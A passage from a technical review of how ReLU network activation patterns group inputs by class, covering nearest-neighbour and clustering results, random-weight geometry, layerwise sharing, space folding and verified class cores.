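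Srivastava and colleagues put the loss from using patterns at 1.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.26 on CIFAR-100. These figures compare patterns with pre-activations, so they isolate the effect of reducing each neuron's value to one bit. Compared with the network itself, patterns lose 1.42 and 9.14 points. Most of the CIFAR-100 loss therefore has other causes. Running k-NN on the winners' values already lost three points relative to the network, and including the losing neurons lost nearly four more.

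For ImageNet, they used 4,096-bit patterns from two convolutional networks. The first was DeCAF, a version of the ReLU network that Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced in 2012. For each validation image, they found the 100 training images with the nearest patterns and used them to vote on the class, giving closer images more weight. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the five with the highest vote totals. This k-NN method had an error rate of 29.2%, against 19.2% for DeCAF itself. For the second, more accurate network, the error rates were 20.4% and 13.5%. Guessing five of the 1,000 classes at random would be wrong 99.5% of the time, so the patterns held a lot of class information, though clearly less than the networks used.

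The same patterns also worked well for finding similar images. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with DiffHash, a method that learns short binary codes from pairs of images labelled as same-class or different-class. They scored the top results by mean average precision, which is higher when images of the right class appear nearer the top of the list. The patterns scored 58.3 over the first five results and 46.7 over the first 100, compared with 61.0 and 49.5 for DiffHash. DiffHash had been trained for this task, while the patterns came from a network trained for ordinary classification.

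Srivastava and colleagues expected the gap between patterns and full activations to close as networks improved. Göring and colleagues found near-equality on CIFAR-100, which fits that expectation, but they tested only small images. Their result doesn't establish that an accurate modern network's patterns would match its full activations on ImageNet, and the 2014 gap of seven to ten points is a reason not to assume so.

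### Weaker evidence for compact groups

A pattern's nearest neighbours can mostly share its class even if the class doesn't form a single compact group. He et al. (2021) tested for compact groups by running K-means as well as k-NN on the patterns of five convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | k-NN accuracy | K-means accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
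| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

In the first four networks, nearly every digit appears to have its own compact cluster. In DenseNet-28, almost all images have neighbours of the right class, but K-means puts about 30% of images in the wrong group. Merged clusters could explain this. If K-means merges two digits into one cluster, and so has to split another digit in two, all the images of one of the merged digits get the wrong label, which is about a tenth of the dataset. Three such mergers, with everything else right, would give an accuracy of about 70%. The digits might overlap or break into pieces in this network, or K-means might have started from bad centres. DenseNet-28 was also by far the narrowest of the five networks, with 6 channels in its first layer compared with 32 in the others.

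Even the high K-means figures deserve some suspicion. An accuracy of 99.95% on the test images would mean five errors in 10,000, compared with 67 for k-NN on the same patterns, which is odd because K-means forms its groups without labels. He and colleagues don't say whether the table refers to training or test images. Their scoring is also ambiguous. They paired every cluster with every label, calculated an accuracy for each pair and reported the highest. If this means that each cluster received its best label and the accuracy covers all images, the result measures how well the clusters match the classes. Read literally, though, the description could mean that they reported the accuracy of the single best cluster.

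The study's results for fully connected networks (MLPs) raise the same doubt. As the layers widened, the accuracy of k-NN and logistic regression rose to more than 90% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10, similar to that of the networks themselves. K-means reached about 70% on both datasets, 20 points above k-NN on CIFAR-10. It is hard to see how clusters could match the classes for 70% of images when the nearest neighbours gave the right answer for only half. The k-NN figures are safer to rely on than the k-means figures because they don't depend on how one labels the clusters.

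He and colleagues used logistic regression to predict class from the activation patterns of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and describe the accuracy as fairly good. This supports linear separability by class in those networks, but it isn't evidence that the patterns group locally or form compact clusters.

Other measurements also suggest that compactness isn't necessary for good neighbourhoods. Göring and colleagues found that their fully connected SVHN networks had not reached neural collapse, a state late in training in which the last-layer outputs of each class shrink towards their average. In most of these networks, the spread within classes was larger than the spread between them. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average output gave at most 60–70% accuracy, while the networks reached about 80%. These measurements include the sizes of the outputs, so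 they are only indirect evidence about the patterns. But they show that pattern k-NN can match the network without each class having collapsed to a point.

### What random weights already do

Some grouping by class should appear before any training, because a layer with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar patterns. The size of this effect follows from a short geometric argument.

If a neuron has zero bias and its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the probability that it is on for one of two inputs and off for the other is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians. The neuron is on for an input x when w · x is positive, where w is its weight vector. For two inputs x and y, only the part of w in the plane containing x, y and the origin affects the signs of w · x and w · y. This part points in a uniformly random direction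 because Gaussian weights favour no direction. The line through the origin perpendicular to it separates the inputs in the plane that turn the neuron on from those that turn it off, and this line passes between x and y with probability θ/π.

The average over all neurons in the layer has the same expected value:

expected normalised Hamming distance = θ/π.

The patterns of two inputs 60 degrees apart therefore differ in a third of their bits on average, and those of inputs at a right angle differ in half. Doubling an image's brightness doesn't change these fractions, because the angle stays the same. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) extends the formula to Gaussian biases by adding the same constant to both inputs as an extra coordinate and using the angle between the extended vectors. For inputs of equal length, this angle is smaller than the original,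 so random biases make the patterns more similar.

A random layer would reproduce the distances in the invented example if same-class inputs were 18 degrees apart (100 bits out of 1,000) and different-class inputs were 54 degrees apart (300 bits). Classes already separated by angle in the raw data will group in the patterns of a wide random layer without any training, but the patterns will show no grouping if the angles don't depend on class.

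The formula gives an average, and narrow layers often deviate far from it. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the standard deviation is about 15 bits with 1,000 neurons, equivalent to an error of less than 3 degrees in the angle. With 50 neurons it is about 3.3 bits, or 12 degrees, so a narrow random layer can easily fail to separate two similar classes.

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, study inputs scaled to length 1. They show that with high probability, for all pairs of inputs at once, the distance between the two inputs' patterns from one random layer differs from the angular distance between the inputs by at most C m^(−1/6) ω^(1/3). Here m is the number of neurons, C is a constant and ω measures how complicated the set of inputs is. Halving this worst-case bound takes 64 times as many neurons.

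Giryes and colleagues link angles to classes by assuming that different classes are separated by large angles. They note that this assumption fails when two classes lie on spheres of different radii centered at the origin, but they consider such cases rare in real data.

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* also argues that random ReLU layers shrink the Euclidean distance between inputs at small angles, which it identifies with the same class, more than between inputs at large angles. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) shows that a single layer does the opposite. With the original paper's weight scaling, the squared distance falls by about half for two nearly parallel inputs of length 1 and by three quarters for two opposite ones. The error doesn't affect the result about Hamming distance, but it removes one reason to expect random layers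 to tighten classes.

A random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs, so the expected distance between their activation patterns shrinks in deeper layers. On the curve that Giryes and colleagues plot, 60 degrees becomes about 52 after one layer and 47 after two, while 30 degrees becomes about 28 and then 27. Pairs that start at 60 and 30 degrees have expected pattern distances of 0.33 and 0.17 in the first layer, and 0.26 and 0.15 in the third. The pair that started farther apart still has the larger distance, but the gap between the two distances is about a third smaller.

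Srivastava and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of the patterns from untrained three-layer networks on MNIST. They saw some structure in the first layer, as the formula predicts, but none in the third, which is the penultimate layer. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) suggests a possible reason: as ordinary random ReLU networks get deeper, they come closer to giving the same output for every input. But three layers is not very deep, and the calculation above leaves two thirds of the gap intact, so the class structure in the third layer may have been too faint for t-SNE to display. Srivastava and colleagues don't report a k-NN test on the same patterns, which would have answered the question.

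He et al. report poor accuracy on an untrained MLP's patterns but give no figure. Their explanation is that a random network may give completely different predictions for inputs in neighbouring regions. That can't be right for inputs close to a shared boundary, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. A likelier cause is that the MLPs they followed through training on MNIST had only 40 to 60 neurons, few enough for chance to distort the angles badly.

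None of the three main studies measures how much of the grouping is due to training. Srivastava and colleagues show patterns from untrained networks only as pictures, He and colleagues describe them only in words, and Göring and colleagues include no untrained networks. None of the studies runs k-NN on the raw pixels, which would show how well the images group by class before any network processes them.

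The omission matters most for MNIST. Comparing raw pixels already classifies most handwritten digits correctly, and a wide random layer roughly preserves the angles between images, so k-NN on its patterns should also do fairly well. Trained patterns give 98 or 99% accuracy, which is better, but perhaps not by much. On CIFAR-10, raw pixels predict class poorly, since two photographs of dogs may have less in common pixel by pixel than a dog and a horse on the same grass. One random layer can't be expected to correct this. Training must therefore have done much to lower the error to the 11% that Srivastava and colleagues found with trained patterns, though a random convolutional network of the same design would be the proper comparison.

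## How the grouping changes from layer to layer

Measuring one layer at a time shows where in a network the grouping arises. Most of the comparisons so far can't show this because they used either one late layer or the whole network. In fully connected networks trained on easy images, nearly every image has its own pattern in the first layer, while most images of a class share the same pattern in deep layers. In ResNet-50, two classes separate less steadily and are fully separated only near the end of the network.

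### Two classes in ResNet-50

In 2023, Jamil and colleagues followed four pairs of ImageNet classes through the 17 layer patterns they recorded in ResNet-50. The pairs were tench (a freshwater fish) and thunder snake, Rhodesian ridgeback (a dog) and monarch butterfly, tench and goldfish, and thunder snake and ringneck snake. Each class has 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. The layer patterns are the same sizes as the outputs of the network's first layer and its 16 residual blocks, so the bits appear to record the states after each block's addition.

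For each pair of classes, a 100 × 100 matrix at each layer gives the normalised Hamming distance between every two validation images, computed on the 1,000 bits most strongly associated with the class labels in the training images. With the images sorted by class, clustering appears as two square blocks of small distances along the diagonal. For tench and thunder snake, faint blocks were visible even in the first layer. The two classes moved closer together in layers 2 to 6 and then apart, with a clear boundary between them by layer 15.

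To get an accuracy from each matrix, Jamil and colleagues used Fiedler partitioning, a method for cutting a graph into two tightly connected parts. It has four steps:

1. Treat each image as a point in a graph, and link every two images with a weight of 1 minus their normalised Hamming distance.
2. Write the weights in a matrix A, and the sum of each image's weights on the diagonal of a matrix D. The difference L = D − A is the graph's *Laplacian*.
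3. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. This *Fiedler vector* contains one number per image.
4. Put the images with negative numbers in one group and those with positive numbers in the other.

The method works because, for any vector v with one number per image,

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of images and wᵢⱼ is the weight of their link. The sum is small when strongly linked images have similar numbers. It is zero if every image has the same number, but that doesn't split anything. The Fiedler vector gives the smallest sum among vectors of length 1 whose entries add up to zero. It must therefore have both positive and negative entries, and strongly linked images tend to get the same sign.

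In the three-neuron example, the link between inputs A and B has weight 1, the link between C and D has weight 0.67, and C's links to A and B each have weight 0.33. D is not linked to A or B. The Fiedler vector is about (0.46, 0.46, −0.20, −0.73), which puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other. C's entry is closest to zero because C has links to both groups.

The table gives the accuracy of the split for tench and thunder snake on the validation images, layer by layer.

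| Layers | Bits per layer | Both classes (%) | Tench (%) | Thunder snake (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 802,816 | 60, 69, 58, 52 | 24, 54, 22, 4 | 96, 84, 94, 100 |
| 5–8 | 401,408 | 76, 81, 83, 59 | 62, 62, 82, 18 | 90, 100, 84, 100 |
| 9–14 | 200,704 | 84, 90, 83, 85, 78, 73 | 74, 86, 66, 72, 56, 46 | 94, 94, 100, 98, 100, 100 |
| 15–17 | 100,352 | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 98 | 100, 100, 100 |

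In layer 4, the split separated two tench images from the other 98. It made no errors in layers 15 and 16 and put one tench image in the wrong group in layer 17.

The split was already more accurate in layers 5 and 6 than in layer 1, even though the classes were still getting closer together there. This is possible because the split depends on how distances between classes compare with distances within them, and both can shrink at once.

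The accuracy also dropped at the end of each series of layers with the same number of bits, then jumped at the start of the next. Residual connections might explain this. Within a series, each residual block adds its correction to an input that has already passed through a ReLU and so is never negative. A neuron that was on stays on unless the correction is negative enough, which could make the pattern hard to change. Where the number of bits changes, the input first passes through a learned convolution, which can make it negative. Jamil and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one pair of classes isn't enough to show that the drops are systematic.

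For the other three pairs, they plotted the accuracy only at layers 1, 5, 10 and 17. Accuracy generally rose with depth and was slightly lower for the two snakes than for the other pairs.

The split uses no labels, but the choice of bits does, so the procedure is not fully unsupervised. Chance differences between the classes in the training images would not carry over to the validation images, so they can't explain the perfect accuracy in layers 15 and 16. But the selected bits are only 1% of layer 15 and 0.12% of layer 1, and the remaining bits could group the images by background or pose instead. Running the same split on 1,000 randomly chosen bits would test this.

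### From unique patterns to shared ones

He et al. measured single layers, without selecting bits, in MLPs with five hidden layers of 40 neurons trained on CIFAR-10. The redundancy ratio of the first layer was almost always zero, but simple classifiers did relatively poorly on its patterns. In higher layers, more images shared patterns and the classifiers did better. Because every layer had 40 neurons, shorter patterns can't explain the increase in sharing. The neurons in later layers must have been more strongly correlated, or more often stuck in one state.

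He and colleagues also combined layers. Classification improved when they started from the first layer and added the later ones, but not when they started from the last layer and added the earlier ones. The 40 bits of the last layer alone did about as well as all 200 bits. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no exact figures.

The most extreme sharing comes from Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of the same form with ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. For each class and layer, they computed the *perplexity* of the patterns, which is roughly the number of patterns in common use. If a pattern occurs for a fraction p of the images in a class, then

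perplexity = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

and the sum runs over all patterns that occur. If all 1,000 images of a class have different patterns, the perplexity is 1,000. If they all share one pattern, it is 1. If 900 share one pattern and the other 100 each have their own, there are 101 distinct patterns but the perplexity is only 2.2. The most common pattern always covers at least a fraction 1/perplexity of the class, so a perplexity below 2 means that more than half of the class shares one pattern.

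The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets have about 1,000 images per class. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, the perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and very near 1 in the later ones. The drop was sharper in wider networks and more gradual on Fashion-MNIST, where the classes are harder to tell apart. Since these were test images, the sharing wasn't limited to images the networks had trained on.

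Davel and colleagues conclude that the late patterns are fully class-specific, but perplexity alone can't establish this. They computed it separately for each class, so it would also be 1 if all ten classes shared the same pattern.

*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, a follow-up co-written by Davel, counted the patterns of 55,000 training images in networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers and checked whether different classes shared any. On MNIST, with 100 neurons per layer, no two images of different classes shared a layer pattern in any layer of the ten networks. The next table gives averages over three random starts for the networks with ten hidden layers. The redundancy ratios are calculated from the counts.

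| Layer | Distinct patterns | Redundancy ratio | Patterns with at least 1,000 images | Splits in decision tree | Tree accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54,739 | 0.005 | 0 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 0.050 | 0 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 0.521 | 0 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 0.905 | 10 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 0.984 | 14 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 6 | 342 | 0.994 | 17 | 10 | 97.84% |
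| 7 | 161 | 0.997 | 13 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 8 | 138 | 0.997 | 17 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 9 | 187 | 0.997 | 13 | 9 | 97.78% |
| 10 | 196 | 0.996 | 15 | 9 | 97.81% |

The decision tree predicts the class by checking one neuron's on/off state at a time. In the first layer it needed 4,682 checks and still misclassified about one in ten test images. From the seventh layer on it needed nine, the minimum for telling ten classes apart. Only 15 of the 196 patterns in the last layer were common, but a tree built from those 15 still classified 95.75% of the test images correctly.

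The accuracy of the trees barely changed after the fourth layer, but the number of patterns kept falling until the eighth. The middle layers thus simplified the patterns without making them noticeably more informative about the class.

### What a later layer can merge or separate

The number of distinct patterns rose from 138 in the eighth layer to 196 in the tenth. It can rise because a layer passes on the sizes of its neurons' outputs as well as their on/off states, so inputs with the same pattern in one layer can have different patterns in the next.

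For example, a network could have one input x and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The first layer's outputs are h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 1, 0). The second layer's pre-activations are h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 and h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.7.

| x | First-layer outputs | First-layer pattern | Second-layer pre-activations | Second-layer pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 10 | −0.3, −0.5 | 00 |
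| 0.6 | 0.6, 0 | 10 | 0.1, −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 10 | 0.4, 0.2 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 0.2 | 11 | 0.3, 0.1 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 1.4, 0.4 | 11 | 0.1, −0.1 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 2, 1 | 11 | −0.5, −0.7 | 00 |

The inputs 0.2 and 0.9 have the same first-layer pattern, but the second layer separates them because h₁ is larger for 0.9. The second layer also merges 0.2 and 2, which have different first-layer patterns, because both second-layer neurons are off for both inputs. The layer outputs two zeros in each case, so no later layer could separate them.

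The same holds for every network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's outputs. As Davel and colleagues point out, those outputs determine everything that follows. If two inputs produce identical outputs in some layer, they have the same patterns in all later layers and the same class scores. In a residual network, this applies to the output of a whole block but not to the neurons inside its branch, because the block's input also bypasses the branch.

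In narrow networks, later layers can separate images of different classes that share a pattern in an earlier layer. In the fifth layer of a ten-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, four unusual 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 images of the digit 3. In a Fashion-MNIST network with 40 neurons per layer, one shirt image shared a pattern with 2,189 trouser images. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on these training images, so the later layers must have separated the classes using the sizes of the fifth-layer outputs.

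Later layers can only discard or rearrange information about the input, so any improvement in classification must come from those changes. On MNIST, the first layer already gave almost every image its own pattern, which is enough in principle to look up each training image's label. The later layers brought images of the same class together, so a simple rule could also classify new images.

### Why this doesn't contradict uniqueness

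He and colleagues found that almost every image has its own pattern, while Davel and colleagues found that most images of a class share one. The results differ mainly because He and colleagues usually joined the patterns of all layers, which can only increase the number of distinct patterns. Both findings hold in the ten-layer MNIST networks, where the last layer had a redundancy ratio of 0.996, but the ratio for the whole network could be no higher than the first layer's 0.005.

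Depth also affects whether images share patterns. Many of the MLPs that He and colleagues trained on MNIST had only one hidden layer, so there were no deep layers in which images could share patterns. In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, nearly every image still had its own pattern in the only hidden layer of the 100-neuron, one-layer networks, even though it was also the last hidden layer. Davel and colleagues found that perplexity dropped in much the same way in networks of different depths. A layer's distance from the input therefore seems to matter more than its distance from the output.

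Göring and colleagues found in 2026 that the accuracy of k-NN on last-layer patterns comes closer to the network's own accuracy in deeper networks. They compared different networks rather than the layers of one network. If grouping depends mainly on the number of layers since the input, the same improvement should also appear from layer to layer within a deep network. The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST suggest that it does, but this may not hold on harder datasets.

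The effect of width depends on the layer. Narrow networks have fewer distinct patterns in the first layer, as the counting argument suggests. Wider networks start with more distinct patterns, but the number drops more sharply in later layers. A wide late layer may also have far fewer useful bits than neurons. In the fully connected networks that Göring and colleagues trained on SVHN, most last-layer neurons were effectively always on or always off once the layers had 512 or more neurons.

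Finally, the datasets and network designs differ. Exact sharing is well documented only for fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. CIFAR-10 images vary more within each class, and the drop was more gradual on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. In convolutional layers, even a small shift of the image can prevent an exact match. Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs using statistics from a small batch of images. Davel and colleagues found that this and other sources of noise in training generally raised the perplexity. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time between a small MNIST network and a large convolutional one, so their separate effects are unknown.

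### Distances along a straight line

Merging can also make the Hamming distance between two inputs' patterns rise and then fall as one input moves away from the other in a straight line, even though the ordinary distance between them keeps increasing. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* calls this *space folding*, by analogy with folding a sheet of paper so that distant points touch.

In the first layer, the distance from the starting pattern never falls along a straight line of inputs, because each bit changes at most once. Each neuron is on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary and off on the other, and a straight line crosses that boundary at most once. Neurons in later layers can switch on and then off again, because their inputs have already passed through a ReLU, which may have bent the line.

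The two-layer example has such a fold. As x increases from 0.2 to 2, the combined pattern of both layers changes from 1000 to 1010, 1011, 1111, 1110 and then 1100. The distances of these patterns from the first are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the pattern at x = 2 is closer to the pattern at x = 0.2 than the pattern at x = 0.9 is. In the second layer alone, x = 0.2 and x = 2 have the same pattern.

The example also shows that the rule given by Shepeleva and colleagues, that two regions share a face exactly when their patterns differ in one position, can fail in networks with more than one hidden layer. The patterns 1000 and 1100 differ in one position, but their regions don't touch, because the first occurs only for x between 0 and 0.5 and the second only for x of at least 1.5. Small changes to the weights would not close the gap.

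*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* measures folding along a path as

folding = 1 − (largest distance from the starting pattern) / (sum of the distances between successive patterns).

In the example, the largest distance is 3 and the five steps add up to 5, so the folding is 0.4. If every step took the pattern farther from the start, the folding would be 0. The value can depend on the direction in which the path is followed. *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) gives the path 000, 111, 001, whose folding is 0.4 in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

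They also state that folding is zero exactly when the distance from the start never falls. This is true if one neuron switches at a time, but not in general. Along the path 000, 110, 101, the distance from the start never falls (0, 2, 2), but the folding is 0.5. This matters in practice because several neurons often switch between one sampled point on a line and the next.

Folding is common in trained MNIST networks. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* examined straight lines between test digits. The share of lines with some folding was 35% in a network with two layers of 30 neurons and 44% in one with three layers of 20. With ten times as many neurons per layer, the shares rose to 97% and 99%. But a line counts if the distance dips even once, and more neurons create more chances for a dip. The amount of folding on the affected lines hardly changed.

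The same work reports a correlation of 0.987 between depth and the amount of folding. This is weak evidence because it comes from at most six networks of 60 neurons, all from the best of five random starts. Lewandowski and colleagues later found more folding on lines between different digits than on lines between images of the same digit. They take this as a sign that networks fold the space within each class, but the result doesn't obviously support that. The midpoint between a 3 and a 7 is a blend that doesn't closely resemble either digit, so its activation pattern could be far from the patterns at both ends of the line.

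A small Hamming distance is therefore not evidence that two inputs are close together, or that the inputs between them have similar patterns. This is useful for classification, because a good classifier should group two handwritten 7s in different positions even though they may have few pixels in common and their average may not look like a 7.

A small distance between two patterns also doesn't guarantee that the network applies similar functions to the two inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that when two patterns differ in one neuron, the matrices of the corresponding affine functions differ by a matrix of rank one, which can change the output in only one direction. Switching d neurons therefore changes the matrix by a rank of at most d. But a matrix that produces ten class scores has a rank of at most ten, so this limit gives no further constraint once two patterns differ in ten or more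 neurons. It also doesn't limit the size of the change.

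## What inputs with similar patterns have in common

A *class core* identifies the neurons on which a class's inputs tend to agree, which Hamming distance doesn't do. It consists of the neurons that are on for at least a chosen fraction δ of the class's inputs and those that are off for at least that fraction. An input matches the core if all the neurons in the first group are on and all those in the second are off. The remaining neurons can be on or off.

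*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) introduced class cores under the name "neural activation patterns". Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski's *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) uses the same name for something different, clusters of real-valued activations.

Suppose five inputs of one class give these patterns over six neurons:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
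| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share on | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

With δ = 1, the core is neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, and all five inputs match it. With δ = 0.8, the core also includes neuron 3 on and neuron 4 off. P, Q and T match it, but R doesn't because its neuron 4 is on, and S doesn't because its neuron 3 is off. With δ = 0.6, the core includes all six neurons, and only P matches it.

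Lowering δ therefore makes the core larger and harder to match. The share of inputs that match the whole core can be well below δ (60% for δ = 0.8 here), because the threshold applies to each neuron separately. Geng and colleagues' formal definition requires a fraction δ of the class to match the whole core, but their procedure, which they describe as approximate, checks one neuron at a time, as in the example.

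A larger core is better at excluding inputs from other classes. For example, an input from another class with the pattern 100101 would match the core for δ = 1 but not the core for δ = 0.8.

### The cores of handwritten digits

Geng and colleagues computed cores from the MNIST training images for a fully connected network with 256 neurons per layer, then counted the test images that matched them. The table shows these counts summed over the ten digits.

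| δ | Test images that match their own digit's core (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The abstract gives 84% as the share of test data covered. This is the result for the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, the highest of the ten digits. The lowest is 71%, for the digit 8.

Geng and colleagues also used Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks, to check whether any possible input could match a core and still receive a different class. For the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, it proved that none could, so the states in that core fix the prediction whatever the other neurons do. With δ = 1, the core covered 99% of the test images of a 1, but Marabou found slightly altered images that matched it and were misclassified. No input could match the cores of two digits with δ =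 0.99, but with δ = 1, for every pair of digits, some input matched both cores.

These cores can include most of a network's hidden neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a network of 1,024 hidden neurons with δ = 0.99, the core has 751 neurons for the digit 0, 745 for the digit 1 and 712 for the digit 4.

The core sizes limit the average distance between patterns within a class. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of a class, two inputs drawn from the class differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is at most 0.02 for a neuron in a core with δ = 0.99 and at most 0.5 for any other neuron. For the digit 0, the 751 core neurons contribute at most 15 differences on average and the other 273 at most 137. Two training images of a 0 therefore differ in less than 15% of positions on average.

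A neuron that is off for every image belongs to all ten cores, so a class can have a large core even if few of its neurons are specific to that class. With δ = 0.99, each digit's core shared between 83% and 91% of its neurons with the core that overlapped it most. The overlap measure appears to count a neuron even if it is on in one core and off in the other, so it can't show how many neuron states the digits share.

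In 2024, Geng and colleagues removed neurons from cores when the class could be guaranteed without them. Their most thorough method lets each neuron in a core, one at a time, be either on or off. If Marabou can still prove that every matching input receives the right class, the method drops that neuron from the core, and otherwise keeps it. They applied this to the MNIST network and to a breast tumour classifier with four layers of 32 neurons, for which they used δ = 0.95.

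| Class | Neurons in the core | Neurons left after removal | Test inputs that match, before | Test inputs that match, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 0 | 751 of 1,024 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 of 1,024 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 of 1,024 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |
| Tumour class 0 | 102 of 128 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Tumour class 1 | 93 of 128 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |

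Before removal, smaller shares of the digits match than in the 2022 paper, where the shares were 79% for the digit 0 and 84% for the digit 1. The two papers appear to use the same network and threshold, and the later one doesn't explain the difference.

The reduced digit cores contain nearly half of the network's hidden neurons. Some of these may be unnecessary, because a neuron went back into the core whenever Marabou's check timed out after five minutes. Trying the neurons in a different order might also have led to a smaller core. But the cores are probably this large mainly because the guarantee covers every possible input, including images that look nothing like a digit. Telling real digits apart takes far fewer neurons. The decision trees in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* needed only nine checks in the last layers.

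Cores are harder to find for more varied images. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,568 ReLUs, Geng and colleagues found no core with δ = 1. In the fully connected layers of VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, the 2024 study estimated cores for five classes but did not prove that they guarantee the class. On average, only about 40% of a class's training images matched its estimated core.

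### Neurons that are on for all or none of a class

Davel and colleagues measured what share of the images in each class turned on each neuron in an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. In the first two layers, most neurons were on for some images of several digits. Deeper in the network, each neuron was on for nearly all the images of a given digit or for none of them. The change was abrupt, and they saw the same behavior in other networks with enough layers and neurons.

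Almost every neuron in those deep layers therefore belongs to the core of every digit, and the digits differ in which neurons are on. A neuron need not be reserved for one digit. Four neurons have 16 on/off combinations, enough to give each of ten digits its own, but then some neurons must be on for several digits. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* describes a similar network whose last hidden layer had one neuron that was on only for images of a 0 and several others that were on for particular combinations of digits.

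Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, looked at what such combinations of classes have in common in an ImageNet classifier. Their neurons were bounded rectifiers instead of ReLUs. A bounded rectifier outputs min(max(kz + 0.5, 0), 1), where z is the neuron's input and k is a slope learned during training. A term in the training objective pushes k upwards, which makes the function closer to a step from 0 to 1. After training, Wu and colleagues replaced it with an actual step function.

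One analysis measured, for each of the 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer, the share of images in each of the 1,000 classes that turned it on. Some neurons were on for every image in certain classes, off for every image in others, and mixed for the rest. One of these neurons separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Two other example neurons had no obvious relation to any category.

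To see what the neurons responded to, Wu and colleagues took one random image from each of several classes and removed pieces until the neuron's state flipped, which left a minimal image that kept the neuron on or off. Of the seven neurons they show, some responded to dogs, animals or car wheels, and others to textures and simple shapes. They labelled one "wings" because it was on for the wings of butterflies and geese, but it was also on for mushrooms, sailing boats and mountains. Classes can therefore share an on state because of an outline unrelated to their meaning.

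Seven neurons out of 4,096 are only illustrations, and the study doesn't report how many neurons were on for every input in a class or for none. The training also pushed every neuron towards two values. Ordinary ReLUs aren't trained this way, so they may separate classes less cleanly.

### Groups broader than a label

Since one neuron separated animals from artificial objects, whole patterns might also group by categories broader than the labels. Jamil and colleagues tested this in ResNet-50 with the Fiedler partitioning they had used for pairs of classes. They combined tench and goldfish into a fish group and compared it first with two species of snake, then with Persian and Egyptian cats. Each comparison used 200 validation images.

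| ReLU layer | Fish against snakes | Fish against cats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 94.5% | 98% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 17 | 99% | 99.5% |

In the last layer, the split misplaced only two images for fish and snakes and one for fish and cats. Jamil and colleagues conclude that classes in the same broad group share features even in earlier layers, but they report accuracies only for the last three layers.

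As with the pairs of classes, the 1,000 bits were chosen using labels, so the result doesn't show that, in the rest of the layer, fish patterns resemble each other more than they resemble snake patterns.

Four classes can be paired in three ways, only one of which puts the two fish together and the two snakes together. A simple control would be to choose the bits that best separate tench and thunder snakes from goldfish and ringneck snakes, then run the same split. If it also reached 99%, the original result would show that the layer contains bits for almost any division of the classes. A much lower accuracy would be good evidence that the fish share something in their patterns.

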